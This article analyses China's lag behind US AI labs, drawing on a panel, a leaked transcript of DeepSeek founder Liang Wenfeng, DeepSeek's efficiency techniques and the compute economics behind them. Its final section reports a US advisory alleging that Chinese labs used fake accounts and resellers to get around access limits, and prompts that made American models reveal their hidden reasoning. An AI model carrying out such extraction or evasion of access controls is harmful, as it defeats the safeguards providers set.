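Yao put most weight on culture. He said China has many talented researchers who will gladly improve on something once it works, but perhaps too few who will try something that might not. Pretraining, for example, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is difficult, but people know it can be done. Nobody knows how to give a model long-term memory or have it keep learning after training, so fewer Chinese researchers want to work on those problems. He also thought that Chinese labs care too much about leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less. Some of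 this might be a matter of time, he added, because OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023.

Caution is hard to separate from scarcity. For the two invented labs, an experiment that needs 5,000 chips for three months and will probably fail would tie up 1% of the American lab's research chips and half of the Chinese lab's. A Chinese research head who turned it down might be just as bold as an American one who approved it. More chips would lead Chinese labs to do more risky research if scarcity is the main cause of their caution, but more of the research they already do if the main cause is culture.

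Lin's chip story is some evidence that culture plays a part. In 2021 the United States had not yet restricted sales of the best Nvidia chips to China, but Alibaba missed its chance to buy them because nobody would commit to a forecast. Lin thinks attitudes to risk matter. He said wealthy Americans backed early electric cars even though the roofs leaked and some drivers died, and he believes wealthy Chinese people would not have done the same. But he sees more appetite for risk among younger researchers.

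Tang agreed about young people and named Lin and Yao as people willing to take risks. He said that Chinese company labs were behind American ones in research, and that the government could help by improving the business environment so that people like Lin could spend more time on new ideas and less on delivery work. Customer demand uses up researchers' time as well as compute. Tang's last condition was persistence, because he thought the environment would never be ideal.

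Yang Qiang pointed out that the internet began in the United States, but that China quickly caught up and applications such as WeChat became world leaders. He expected many kinds of consumer AI product to flourish in China and business products to catch up quickly, perhaps by copying Palantir, an American company that adapts AI to each client's operations. He did not mention compute. His argument is a reason to expect good Chinese applications, but it is weaker evidence about who will have the best model.

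### What the speakers have said since

In Geopolitechs' account of the panel, Li then asked Lin whether the widening compute gap frightened him. Lin said that people in his field couldn't allow themselves to be afraid, and that he could accept not having the strongest model if his own was useful to society. Lin has since left Alibaba. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reports that he launched a startup in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, in August 2026 with backing from Tencent and a state fund.

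Chi Zhang, a former colleague of Lin's who runs the finance-industry business at Alibaba's cloud division, sounded more optimistic about the gap in June. Zhang said that China still lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in frontier models (South China Morning Post, 2026). This doesn't contradict Lin's estimate, since a short lag is compatible with a small chance of overtaking.

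Yao spoke at a Tencent conference the same month. Deng (2026) covered the event in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, where the lag was Tencent's own slow start in AI. Yao's view on resources seemed a little closer to Lin's than it had in January. He said that the first requirement for building good foundation models was ample resources, according to Caijing's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026). He also said that a fairly small model that could match a large one on most tasks might be worth more in China today. Small models need less computing power and cost less to run, so they would suit a country with too few chips and one where customers won't pay much equally well.

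By the summer, foreign observers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai thought Chinese labs had adjusted to the compute shortage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but counts the engineering time labs spend adapting their models to Chinese chips as one of its drawbacks. This somewhat weakens Lin's case for scarcity, because engineers rewriting software for a different chip aren't working on the next model.

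On 21 November, Tencent's AI team, including Yao, answered questions on Reddit about its new model, Hy4. The team said that Hy4 had a lot of room for improvement and that the team was aiming for a much bigger successor, without deliberately chasing leaderboards, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. A much bigger model will probably need more compute to train and serve, so Tencent seems to expect to get the chips.

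## Liang Wenfeng's May 2026 account of DeepSeek's lag and compute

DeepSeek sent nobody to the January summit, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Liang also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work. According to a leaked transcript, he spent almost four hours on 20 May 2026 telling investors how DeepSeek works, how far behind the United States it is and how many chips it has. He blamed the lag almost entirely on compute, but some of his other remarks at the meeting don't fit that explanation.

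### Where the transcript came from

The transcript began to spread as a PDF on the evening of 22 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The file is dated 20 May. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reproduces the text and says that speech-recognition software transcribed a recording, which an AI then tidied without marking who was speaking. It warns that names, numbers and wording may be wrong.

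That week, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document. In late October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described it as unconfirmed.

The best evidence that the transcript is genuine comes from 李 and 温 (2026), reporters at the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. For *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, they checked it with investors in DeepSeek, who said that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were authentic. As indirect evidence, Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round that same week, partly because online reports of Liang's comments to investors had frustrated him. But a forgery might have frustrated him just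 as much, and Bloomberg, which employs Fan and Li, had not verified the text.

Liang probably did say most of this, but any single word or number could be a mistake. The fullest version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, contains some obvious errors. It has Liang saying that DeepSeek can't afford to "call" the largest models, where the newspaper has "train", a difference of one Chinese character. It also has an investor asking about catching up with "MILES" and reaching the "Office" level. The Low Down (2026), which translated part of the meeting into English, explains "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek wouldn't need to catch up with its own software. The investor more likely meant Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, especially as another investor asked about "O4.7".

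The figures Liang repeated are the safest to rely on. He gave DeepSeek's chip count twice, its share of US compute twice and the size of the largest models three times. The moderator asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures such as the number of chips, so Liang wasn't trying to influence the public, though he did have investors to please.

### A lag of one to two years, after several other figures

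Liang gave five different figures for the lag in about three sentences. He first said 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12. Putting it simply, he said "we" are two years behind and do the job with a twentieth of the US compute. He then changed the lag to one to two years and repeated the compute figure.

News reports drew on different parts of Liang's account. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported a lag of six to 18 months for China's AI industry. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported a lag of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek. The transcript supports either reading, since Liang used "we" for both his company and the country, sometimes in the same answer. 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a version edited by Tencent's technology news service, has the same numbers, but it is probably not an independent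 record because its wording is so close to the leaked file's.

"One to two years" is the fairest short summary of Liang's estimate because he ended on it, but it is best quoted with his other figure of six to 12 months. One to two years is well above the six months that Kai-Fu Lee estimated in September.

Liang's remarks about model size help narrow the range. Asked about DeepSeek's current models, which use about 50 billion active parameters, he said that at this size they would end up close to a rival model, probably Opus, whose name the software seems to have garbled. He thought the gap to the same company's large unreleased model was still big, and that DeepSeek would need perhaps 150 billion active parameters to close it. DeepSeek could begin training a model of that size at the end of 2026 if things went well, or in 2027 if not. Such a model could hardly come out before the spring of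 2027, about a year after the meeting, and the American model already existed. That implies a lag of at least a year behind the best unreleased US model, and less behind the best one available to customers. Liang may have been switching between these two comparisons when he gave several figures for the lag, though he didn't say so.

Liang also sounded much more hopeful at one point, saying that Chinese models could be about as good as foreign ones within a year or two and might be able to replace them in 2026. He limited this to the current way of building AI and said the result would still not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can. He may have said "agent", a model that carries out tasks by itself, where the transcript has "AI" here. Someone can expect Chinese agents to do most of today's jobs by December and still think the best American model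 will be a year ahead.

Liang aimed to cut the lag to six months or even three. Zhang reported this target but left out that Liang wanted to reach it with "one part in several" of the US compute, rather than the present twentieth. The Chinese phrase usually means between a third and a ninth, so he expected DeepSeek to need at least twice its present share of compute, and probably more, to close most of the gap. He thought it possible to overtake the Americans in a few chosen areas, but called overtaking them in everything unrealistic while they had at least ten times as much compute.

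### What "a twentieth of the compute" could mean

Liang didn't say which compute he was comparing. If he meant all of DeepSeek's chips, an American rival would have the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H-series chips, 20 times DeepSeek's 20,000. The rival would have to be a single lab, since the United States as a whole has far more. He may instead have meant the compute for training one model. He put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters, 16 times DeepSeek's 50 billion, so training on the same amount of text would take 16 times the compute, which is close to his rough figure of 20.

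The fraction is also less impressive than it sounds, because a lab that follows later needs less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fivefold a year, as Lee says running costs do, a lab a year behind needs a fifth of the original compute, and only has to reduce that fourfold itself to reach a twentieth. With a lag of 22 months, it wouldn't have to make any reduction itself. Liang seemed to accept part of this when he told the investors that being behind has an advantage, since it gives a lab more time to find clever methods.

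### 20,000 chips and a model with 800 billion active parameters

Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips in May, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. H-equivalents measure the processing power of a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H-series chips. He didn't say which H-series chip he meant, but this matters only if it was the H20, which is much weaker than the others. 虎嗅网's summary for search engines gives 20,000 as the total for all of China, which is clearly wrong.

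This is a small number for a well-known lab, not much more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. If most of DeepSeek's chips were new, it had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents at the start of 2026.

The introduction to the English translation of journalist Lily Yu's 2024 interview with Liang cites an analyst's much higher guess, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100 and the H20). Both figures could be right if most of those chips were H20s, because 50,000 H20s have the processing power of only about 7,500 H100s. Otherwise, the guess was far too high or Liang's figure was too low.

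More machines were due over the following months, but Liang said that even these would only let DeepSeek run more experiments on models of its present size. He probably meant tens of billions of parameters, although TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) gives the size as about ten billion. The transcript has "ten" at one point, but it has "tens of" billions in the next sentence and everywhere else Liang mentions the size, so the transcription software probably dropped a character.

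He said that the largest Chinese models also had tens of billions of active parameters, about a tenth of the 800 billion he gave for the largest American one. US labs don't publish this number for their best models, and he didn't say where he got his figure. He estimated that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting any used for research.

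As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with ten times the active parameters therefore needs ten times the compute if it is trained on the same text. But developers usually train a larger model on more text to make full use of its extra parameters, and if the text grows in proportion, compute rises a hundredfold. The table starts from a hypothetical model with 80 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, and assumes that chips run at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

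| | 80 billion active parameters | 800 billion, same text | 800 billion, ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Operations | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Time on 20,000 H-equivalents | 3 weeks | 7 months | Almost 6 years |
| Time on 50,000 GB300s | 3 days | 5 weeks | 11 months |

Liang's 50,000 GB300 chips look reasonable for a run between the two cases. Each has about two and a half times the processing power of an H100, so together they would equal roughly 125,000 H100s, six times what DeepSeek had.

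Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest kind of model even if it spent everything it had just raised, but also that it could train one if it insisted. The middle column also helps to explain this apparent contradiction. DeepSeek could in principle spend seven months training the model on every chip it owned, but during that time it could run no experiments and serve no customers. It would also have to choose the design without testing it properly first. His real complaint was that DeepSeek couldn't do enough research before such a run.

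Nor could DeepSeek afford to use the model afterwards, he said. Each answer would need about ten times as much compute as before.

### Whether the talent gap is really a compute gap

Liang claimed that every visible difference between US and Chinese AI, whether in talent, models or applications, comes from the difference in compute.

Liang began with talent, saying that Chinese and American labs draw on "the same group of people" because many researchers in the United States are Chinese. He thought it was fairly random who had gone abroad, and that slightly less than half of the very brightest had stayed in China, so the two countries start out about equal. But researchers learn by running experiments, and those in China run fewer because they have fewer chips. He argued that this leaves them with less experience after a few years, so a lack of compute produces what looks like a talent gap.

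Liang's explanation is plausible and fits Lin Junyang's account of a Qwen team that had to test its ideas on a smaller model than it wanted. If Liang is right, Chinese labs would not catch up as soon as the chips arrived, because their researchers would still need time to run experiments and learn from them.

But some of what he told the investors at the same meeting conflicts with this. He said that shortages of skilled people never last, and that this one had already eased greatly because companies train people quickly. Chinese labs were still very short of chips at the time, so if their researchers improved a lot anyway, experience must depend on more than chips.

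He also said that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's only essential interest, and that money and resources were not a problem. He seems to have meant that a chip shortage would only delay DeepSeek by half a year or a year, whereas losing its best people could stop it from reaching its goal. That worry would make little sense if researchers differed only in how many chips they had used. The two views are compatible if compute explains most of the gap between the US and China, and people explain most of the differences among Chinese labs, none of which has enough chips, but "every difference" would still be an overstatement.

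The biggest exception is research on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training, as an employee does in a new job. Liang thought this was the next major step in AI and that nobody had found a method that worked. He said that looking for one takes very few chips because it depends on ideas, and he called it a lucky draw that anyone can enter. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek tries to leave its staff half their time for their own ideas.

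If he is right about that, a lab with a twentieth of the compute could make the next breakthrough, but it would be at a disadvantage again once it had to test the idea on a large model. Tencent's Yao Shunyu, by contrast, said in January that few Chinese researchers want to work on problems such as continual learning, and he blamed culture more than chips.

### Labelled data is short for other reasons

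Labelled data is another exception, and a large one by Liang's account, since he said that data is almost half of a model. It consists of examples that people have written, corrected or graded. Labs use it mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on a lot of text into one that does useful work. For difficult subjects, the labellers have to be experts.

In answer to a written question, Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't pay for as much high-quality data labelling as the Americans because of its level of investment. Chinese labour is no cheaper for this kind of work. DeepSeek therefore began with the data that was cheapest to label, and half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves.

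Later an investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the funding round. Liang now said the limit was time. American labs had started earlier, with more capital and chips, while Chinese labs had been doing post-training seriously for only about half a year. He said Chinese labs were already expanding as fast as they could, and that neither money nor chips were holding them back. He expected them to have largely solved the problem within a year.

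The new funding may explain the difference. Money could have been the limit until spring 2026, and the time needed to find and train labellers could be the limit now. Compute is not the cause in either case, and Liang's forecast implies that part of the US lead will disappear by mid-2027 even if Chinese labs get no more chips.

The shortage also takes up researchers' time. Scientists who spend the day grading answers aren't designing experiments, so DeepSeek leaves some research undone because too few researchers are free to do it.

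### What export controls cause and what money causes

Liang gave two reasons for the compute shortage itself. Chinese companies can't buy the chips they want, and they invest less than American ones.

For DeepSeek in 2026, the first reason mattered more. It had just raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. He said he would gladly spend all of it on chips within six months, but that spending even 20 billion by the end of the year would be a superb result for his purchasing department. DeepSeek had enough money, but it expected to have 30 billion yuan left over because it couldn't find enough chips at a reasonable price.

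The reason for DeepSeek's compute shortage in earlier years is less clear. DeepSeek had taken no outside investment in those years, and Liang said that it had relatively little compute in 2025 and was now expanding "very aggressively". Most of its chips arrived while the export controls were in force, so it could probably have bought some of them sooner if it had raised money sooner, and part of the shortage resulted from its decision to stay small and independent.

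The two causes are also hard to separate because scarcity raises prices. The 50,000 GB300s that Liang wanted for a very large model have about as much processing power as 125,000 H200s. In late October 2026, an H200 in a server cost around 750,000 yuan on the mainland, so that many would have cost about 94 billion yuan, far more than DeepSeek raised. A year earlier the price was a third as much, and they would have cost about 31 billion. Prices in May were presumably in between. Liang says that DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model, but that is partly because the controls and Beijing's own limits on imports raised prices.

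Without any controls, however, money would soon limit DeepSeek's compute. An investor at the meeting said that the largest AI companies might each be spending around $100 billion. DeepSeek's entire funding round is about 7% of that, close to the 5% that Liang estimated for its share of US compute. These figures are rough, and DeepSeek will spend its funding over several years, but they suggest that even with free access to Nvidia's chips it would have far less compute than its American rivals. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much richer and would gain more from that access.

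Liang also said that China has far too many companies building the most capable models, compared with perhaps three in the United States, a problem that neither money nor chips would solve. He said the Chinese companies all do much the same work, each with a small share of the chips. He expected most of them to give up once they saw that profits would be modest, leaving three or four.

If 12 labs with equal shares of chips merged into four, each would have three times as many, and a lab with a twentieth of an American rival's compute would have about a seventh. That is within the range Liang was aiming for, and it would not require any more chips to enter China. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the largest companies use most of their chips to serve customers and would still have to do so after merging. DeepSeek and others also publish their methods, which already saves rivals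 from duplicating some of their research. And with fewer labs, fewer teams would be trying unusual ideas.

| Shortage Liang described | Effect of more money | Effect of ending US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Some help, at high prices | Large, if Beijing lets the chips in |
| Investment | Solves it | Each yuan would buy more chips |
| Labelled data | Little now, since the limit is time | None directly |
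| Chips split among too many labs | Might keep more labs going | Every lab would have more, but they would still duplicate work |

### How his explanation has changed since 2024

In July 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, Liang gave Yu a different account. He said that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But he put much less weight on chips when he talked about China as a whole. He said Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He thought the real gap was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years that China was commonly said to be behind.

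He also thought then that Chinese labs used compute badly. The best of them might need twice as much as the best in the world because of weaker model designs and training methods. They might also need twice as much data for the same result, which doubles the compute again:

2 × 2 = 4 times the compute

A disadvantage of this kind multiplies any shortage of chips. A Chinese lab with half as many chips as an American lab could have done only as much as the American lab could do with an eighth of its own chips.

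By 2026 Liang was saying that DeepSeek managed with a twentieth of the US compute. The 2024 figure, four times as much compute as the US, was for matching the best results of the day, while the 2026 figure was for matching them a year or two late. The change therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek became more efficient than the American labs, even if it removed the whole fourfold disadvantage.

Liang may have changed his explanation because the facts changed. As Chinese labs got better at designing models and American labs built much larger ones, the number of chips would have mattered more. But his audience had also changed. In 2024 he was talking to a journalist and had no plans to raise money. In 2026 he was talking to investors and wanted to spend most of their money on chips, so it suited him to say that DeepSeek lacked chips. However, he also told them that their money couldn't buy enough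 chips, which a founder wouldn't say just to please investors.

Liang's estimate of the lag hardly changed between 2024, when he repeated the figure of "one or two years", and 2026, when he settled on one to two years. In that time DeepSeek became famous for doing a lot with few chips. If both estimates were right, Chinese labs kept pace with American labs over those two years without gaining on them.

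## DeepSeek's models as a test of catching up through efficiency

Liang hopes to cut DeepSeek's lag to six months or less with far fewer chips than its American rivals have. Whether he can depends partly on how much work DeepSeek gets out of each chip. That is easier to check than most of what he told investors, because DeepSeek publishes technical reports and lets anyone download its models. The two most useful reports are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the model released as a preview in April, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), on a smaller successor from September.

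In the leaked transcript, Liang said lower costs let DeepSeek train a bigger model on the same chips, whereas a large company can add chips. He also said DeepSeek chose the size of its models because of its compute limits, not because it thought they were big enough.

### Using a small part of the model at a time

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. This design is a mixture of experts. Most of the parameters sit in many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest for that token. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token.

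DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size with every parameter active would have taken 33 times as much, but this exaggerates the saving, since that model would also have been better than Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, is a fairer comparison. It took about four times as much compute as Pro and was much weaker, though DeepSeek had two more years of research to draw on.

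The drawback of this design is that the chips must hold all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory, because the model might use any of them for the next token. The experts are also spread over many chips, so data has to travel between chips constantly. The first US controls led Nvidia to slow the links between the chips it sold in China. For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into groups, so that the chips calculate for one group while they send the data for the next. DeepSeek reports that this overlap made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without it.

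V4.1-Flash saves further compute when processing prompts. It uses only eight billion parameters for each prompt token, compared with 16 billion for each token it generates, because most of the prompt passes through only the first half of the network. This saving matters most for agents, which process far more text than they generate.

DeepSeek says that before post-training, V4.1-Flash had about the same knowledge, reasoning and coding ability as Pro. With 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, its main training run would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of Pro's. That is a big improvement for models released about five months apart, and it is good evidence of efficiency because both models are DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data, so the model's design may not account for all of it.

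### Compressed attention memory

To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model uses the earlier text through a process called attention. For each earlier token, it stores a key, which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, the information the token contributes. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory at a million tokens.

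V4 shrinks the cache in two ways. Some layers merge each short run of tokens into one entry and then use only the most relevant entries. Others merge much longer runs and use all the entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby text usually matters most. With a million tokens of context, Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and a tenth of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. The saving would be much smaller on short questions, where the cache is small anyway.

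In V4.1-Flash, several layers share one cache. The cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. A million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes. With the first model, they would take about 390 gigabytes and fill the memory of almost three H200s.

A chip that uses less memory per user can serve more users at once. This helps Chinese labs more than American ones, because the United States also restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. If Lin Junyang is right that serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's compute, serving them more efficiently is also one of the quickest ways for a Chinese lab to free chips for research.

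### Fewer bits per number

DeepSeek also saves compute by storing numbers less precisely. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. Rounding errors can build up over billions of operations, so engineers keep 16 bits where errors do the most harm. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was one of the first very large models trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic.

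V4 stores most of its cache in 8 bits, which nearly halves the cache's size compared with 16 bits, and stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits. DeepSeek applies the rounding during post-training so that the model learns to work with it. The 4-bit parameters save memory but don't yet speed up calculations, because current chips handle the mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit numbers alone. DeepSeek thinks future chips could handle the mixture a third more efficiently.

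DeepSeek was still short of chips. Lawfare relays a Chinese technology blogger's report that V4 handled only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash. DeepSeek added image support in V4.1-Flash.

### What V3's $5.6 million covered

V3 made DeepSeek famous for cheap training. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report lists 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

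The number of hours is believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in that many hours, each chip would have had to do about 340 trillion operations a second, which is reasonable for a chip that can do about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

The $5.6 million figure covered only the final training of one model. DeepSeek said at the time that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also left out salaries, and it was based on the price of renting chips rather than buying them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which at perhaps $30,000 each would have cost around $60 million to buy. It was therefore a mistake to compare the figure with an American lab's whole budget, as many people did in early 2025.

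If DeepSeek's chips did as much work per hour for V4 as they had for V3, the main training run for V4 Pro took about eight million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $16 million, an estimate that leaves out the same costs.

### DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag

In the V4 report, DeepSeek estimates the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", but only for reasoning. It inferred this from standard reasoning benchmarks, on which Pro at its highest effort setting beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

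This is much shorter than the one to two years that Liang gave investors about a month later. The report compared V4 with models the public could use, on tests that DeepSeek chose, while Liang seems to have been thinking partly of the largest unreleased models. Outsiders thought the report's estimate was too low. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* remarked that the lag "feels further". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no evidence in V4 that the gap was shrinking. According to 巨潮WAVE's *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (2026), US government testers at CAISI put the lag at about eight months, based on tests that included benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported.

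The estimated lead depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. The same Chinese column reports that Kai-Fu Lee told the *Wall Street Journal* the US lead was about 15 months when measured against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is well above his other 2026 estimates.

DeepSeek made a bolder claim in September, though it did not estimate the gap in months. It said that V4.1-Flash could match closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks and complete over 95% of real-world tasks. The remaining tasks may include much of the most valuable work. DeepSeek conceded that the model was behind on scientific work that needs expert knowledge and, overall, on work with images.

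### How efficient DeepSeek has to be

Suppose an American lab has 20 times DeepSeek's compute, and leading labs' compute grows g-fold a year. L years ago, when the American lab built a model as good as DeepSeek's present one, it had 20 ÷ g^L times as much compute as DeepSeek has now. So:

efficiency advantage = 20 ÷ g^L

An advantage of 4 means that DeepSeek needed a quarter of the compute the American lab had when it reached the same level. An advantage below 1 means that DeepSeek needed more.

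The right value of g depends on the kind of compute. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a likely range of four to six. At the Beijing panel, Li Guangmi said that leading labs' compute grows about tenfold a year. The lowest figure in the table, 2.5, is the yearly growth in the total power of AI chips sold. It is probably too low for the leaders, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world overall.

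| Lag | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 6 months | 13 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 months | 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 24 months | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency depends heavily on the lag. With fivefold annual growth, the V4 report's lag of three to six months implies that DeepSeek is 9 to 13 times as efficient as the American lab was. Liang's one to two years implies that it is at most 4 times as efficient and may have no advantage. Anyone who cites "a twentieth of the compute" as proof of DeepSeek's efficiency therefore has to state the assumed lag. With tenfold growth, a lag of 18 months would mean that DeepSeek used compute less efficiently than the American lab had. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's technical reports, and tenfold may be too high.

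To cut the lag to six months with a twentieth of the compute, DeepSeek would need an advantage of 9. That is more than twice the 4 it has if the lag is now 12 months, and five times the 1.8 it has if the lag is 18. Cutting the lag to three months would take an advantage of 13. I would be surprised if a lab could gain that much on rivals who are also improving, but Liang didn't promise to. He expected DeepSeek to have between a third and a ninth of the US compute by then. Replacing the 20 in the formula with 9 gives an advantage of 4 at six months. If the lag is now 12 months, DeepSeek already has that advantage, so with enough chips it could halve its lag without becoming more efficient relative to American labs.

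Even if American labs' compute grew only 2.5-fold, DeepSeek would need to go from 20,000 H-equivalents to about 110,000 to reach a ninth of it within a year. The 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised would buy about 67,000 H200s at the mainland price in late October. Liang's target therefore depends more on cheaper chips or more money than on better engineering.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is the general progress of the field. It compares DeepSeek today with an American lab of a year or two ago, which lacked knowledge that every lab now has. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, DeepSeek's fourfold advantage over an American lab of a year ago is only 1.3-fold over the same lab today. The advantage disappears if the compute needed falls at the fivefold rate that Lee gives for running costs.

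The formula also treats all compute as one quantity, but its result can differ greatly depending on whether compute means chips owned or the compute used for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50 times as many as Pro's main run. V4's results against later models suggest that it is at least as good as Grok 4. If so, DeepSeek looks extraordinarily efficient when measured by training compute. But the figure for Pro excludes post-training, and xAI was known for using compute freely.

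Data is also an input, and Liang called it almost half of a model. A lab that gets good data cheaply will look efficient in this calculation however well it uses its chips.

### Whether American labs can use the same methods

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them with more chips. If a new method halves the compute everyone needs, an American lab with 20 times DeepSeek's compute can still do 20 times as much.

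Liang's partial reply is that even when DeepSeek explains everything, other companies find it hard to run its models as cheaply, because doing so takes a lot of engineering and large companies struggle to organise it. He guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's. His argument may well hold for companies that host DeepSeek's models as one product among many, but it is less convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on their own models, employ excellent engineers and would save billions of dollars by making those models cheaper to run.

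A better reply is that some of the methods are less useful to a lab with good chips. Hiding communication delays between chips helps most when the links are slow, and a small cache helps most when memory is scarce. DeepSeek can also keep an advantage by improving faster than others copy it, as V4.1-Flash suggests it might. However, American labs may already have found similar savings and kept them secret, in which case they have less to copy and DeepSeek's advantage is smaller than it appears.

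DeepSeek also uses ideas from American researchers and companies. V4 uses Muon, the training method that doubled Moonshot's token efficiency. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, published it with colleagues in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it to large models. V4.1-Flash processes input with less compute by building on YOCO, a design that came partly from Microsoft. Open research probably helps the follower more than the leader overall, since the follower has more to learn, but it isn't an efficiency advantage that only China has.

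### How much DeepSeek saves by following

Like other Chinese labs, DeepSeek saves money by following American labs, which have already paid for many of the failed experiments. But this explains its models' capabilities better than their efficiency. No American lab had published a recipe for V4's attention mechanism. DeepSeek had to find out for itself that an earlier way of widening the connections between layers often made training unstable, and then work out a fix. Five months after V4, it dropped one of the model's two compression methods in V4.1-Flash because a simpler design worked. This looks like the trial and error of original research, which DeepSeek did with a small supply of chips.

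### The distillation dispute

The US government argues that part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from copying. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", training their own models on the outputs of American ones. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. They had allegedly used fake accounts and resellers to get around access limits, and prompts to make the models write out their hidden reasoning. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

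According to Just Security, Anthropic had already made this accusation in February, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House took up the issue in April.

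The advisory calls V3's $5.6 million cost "misleading" because it excludes the true cost of distilled data. But most of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out in 2025, after V3's release in December 2024. They could have helped DeepSeek update V3, but only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have helped train the version that cost $5.6 million.

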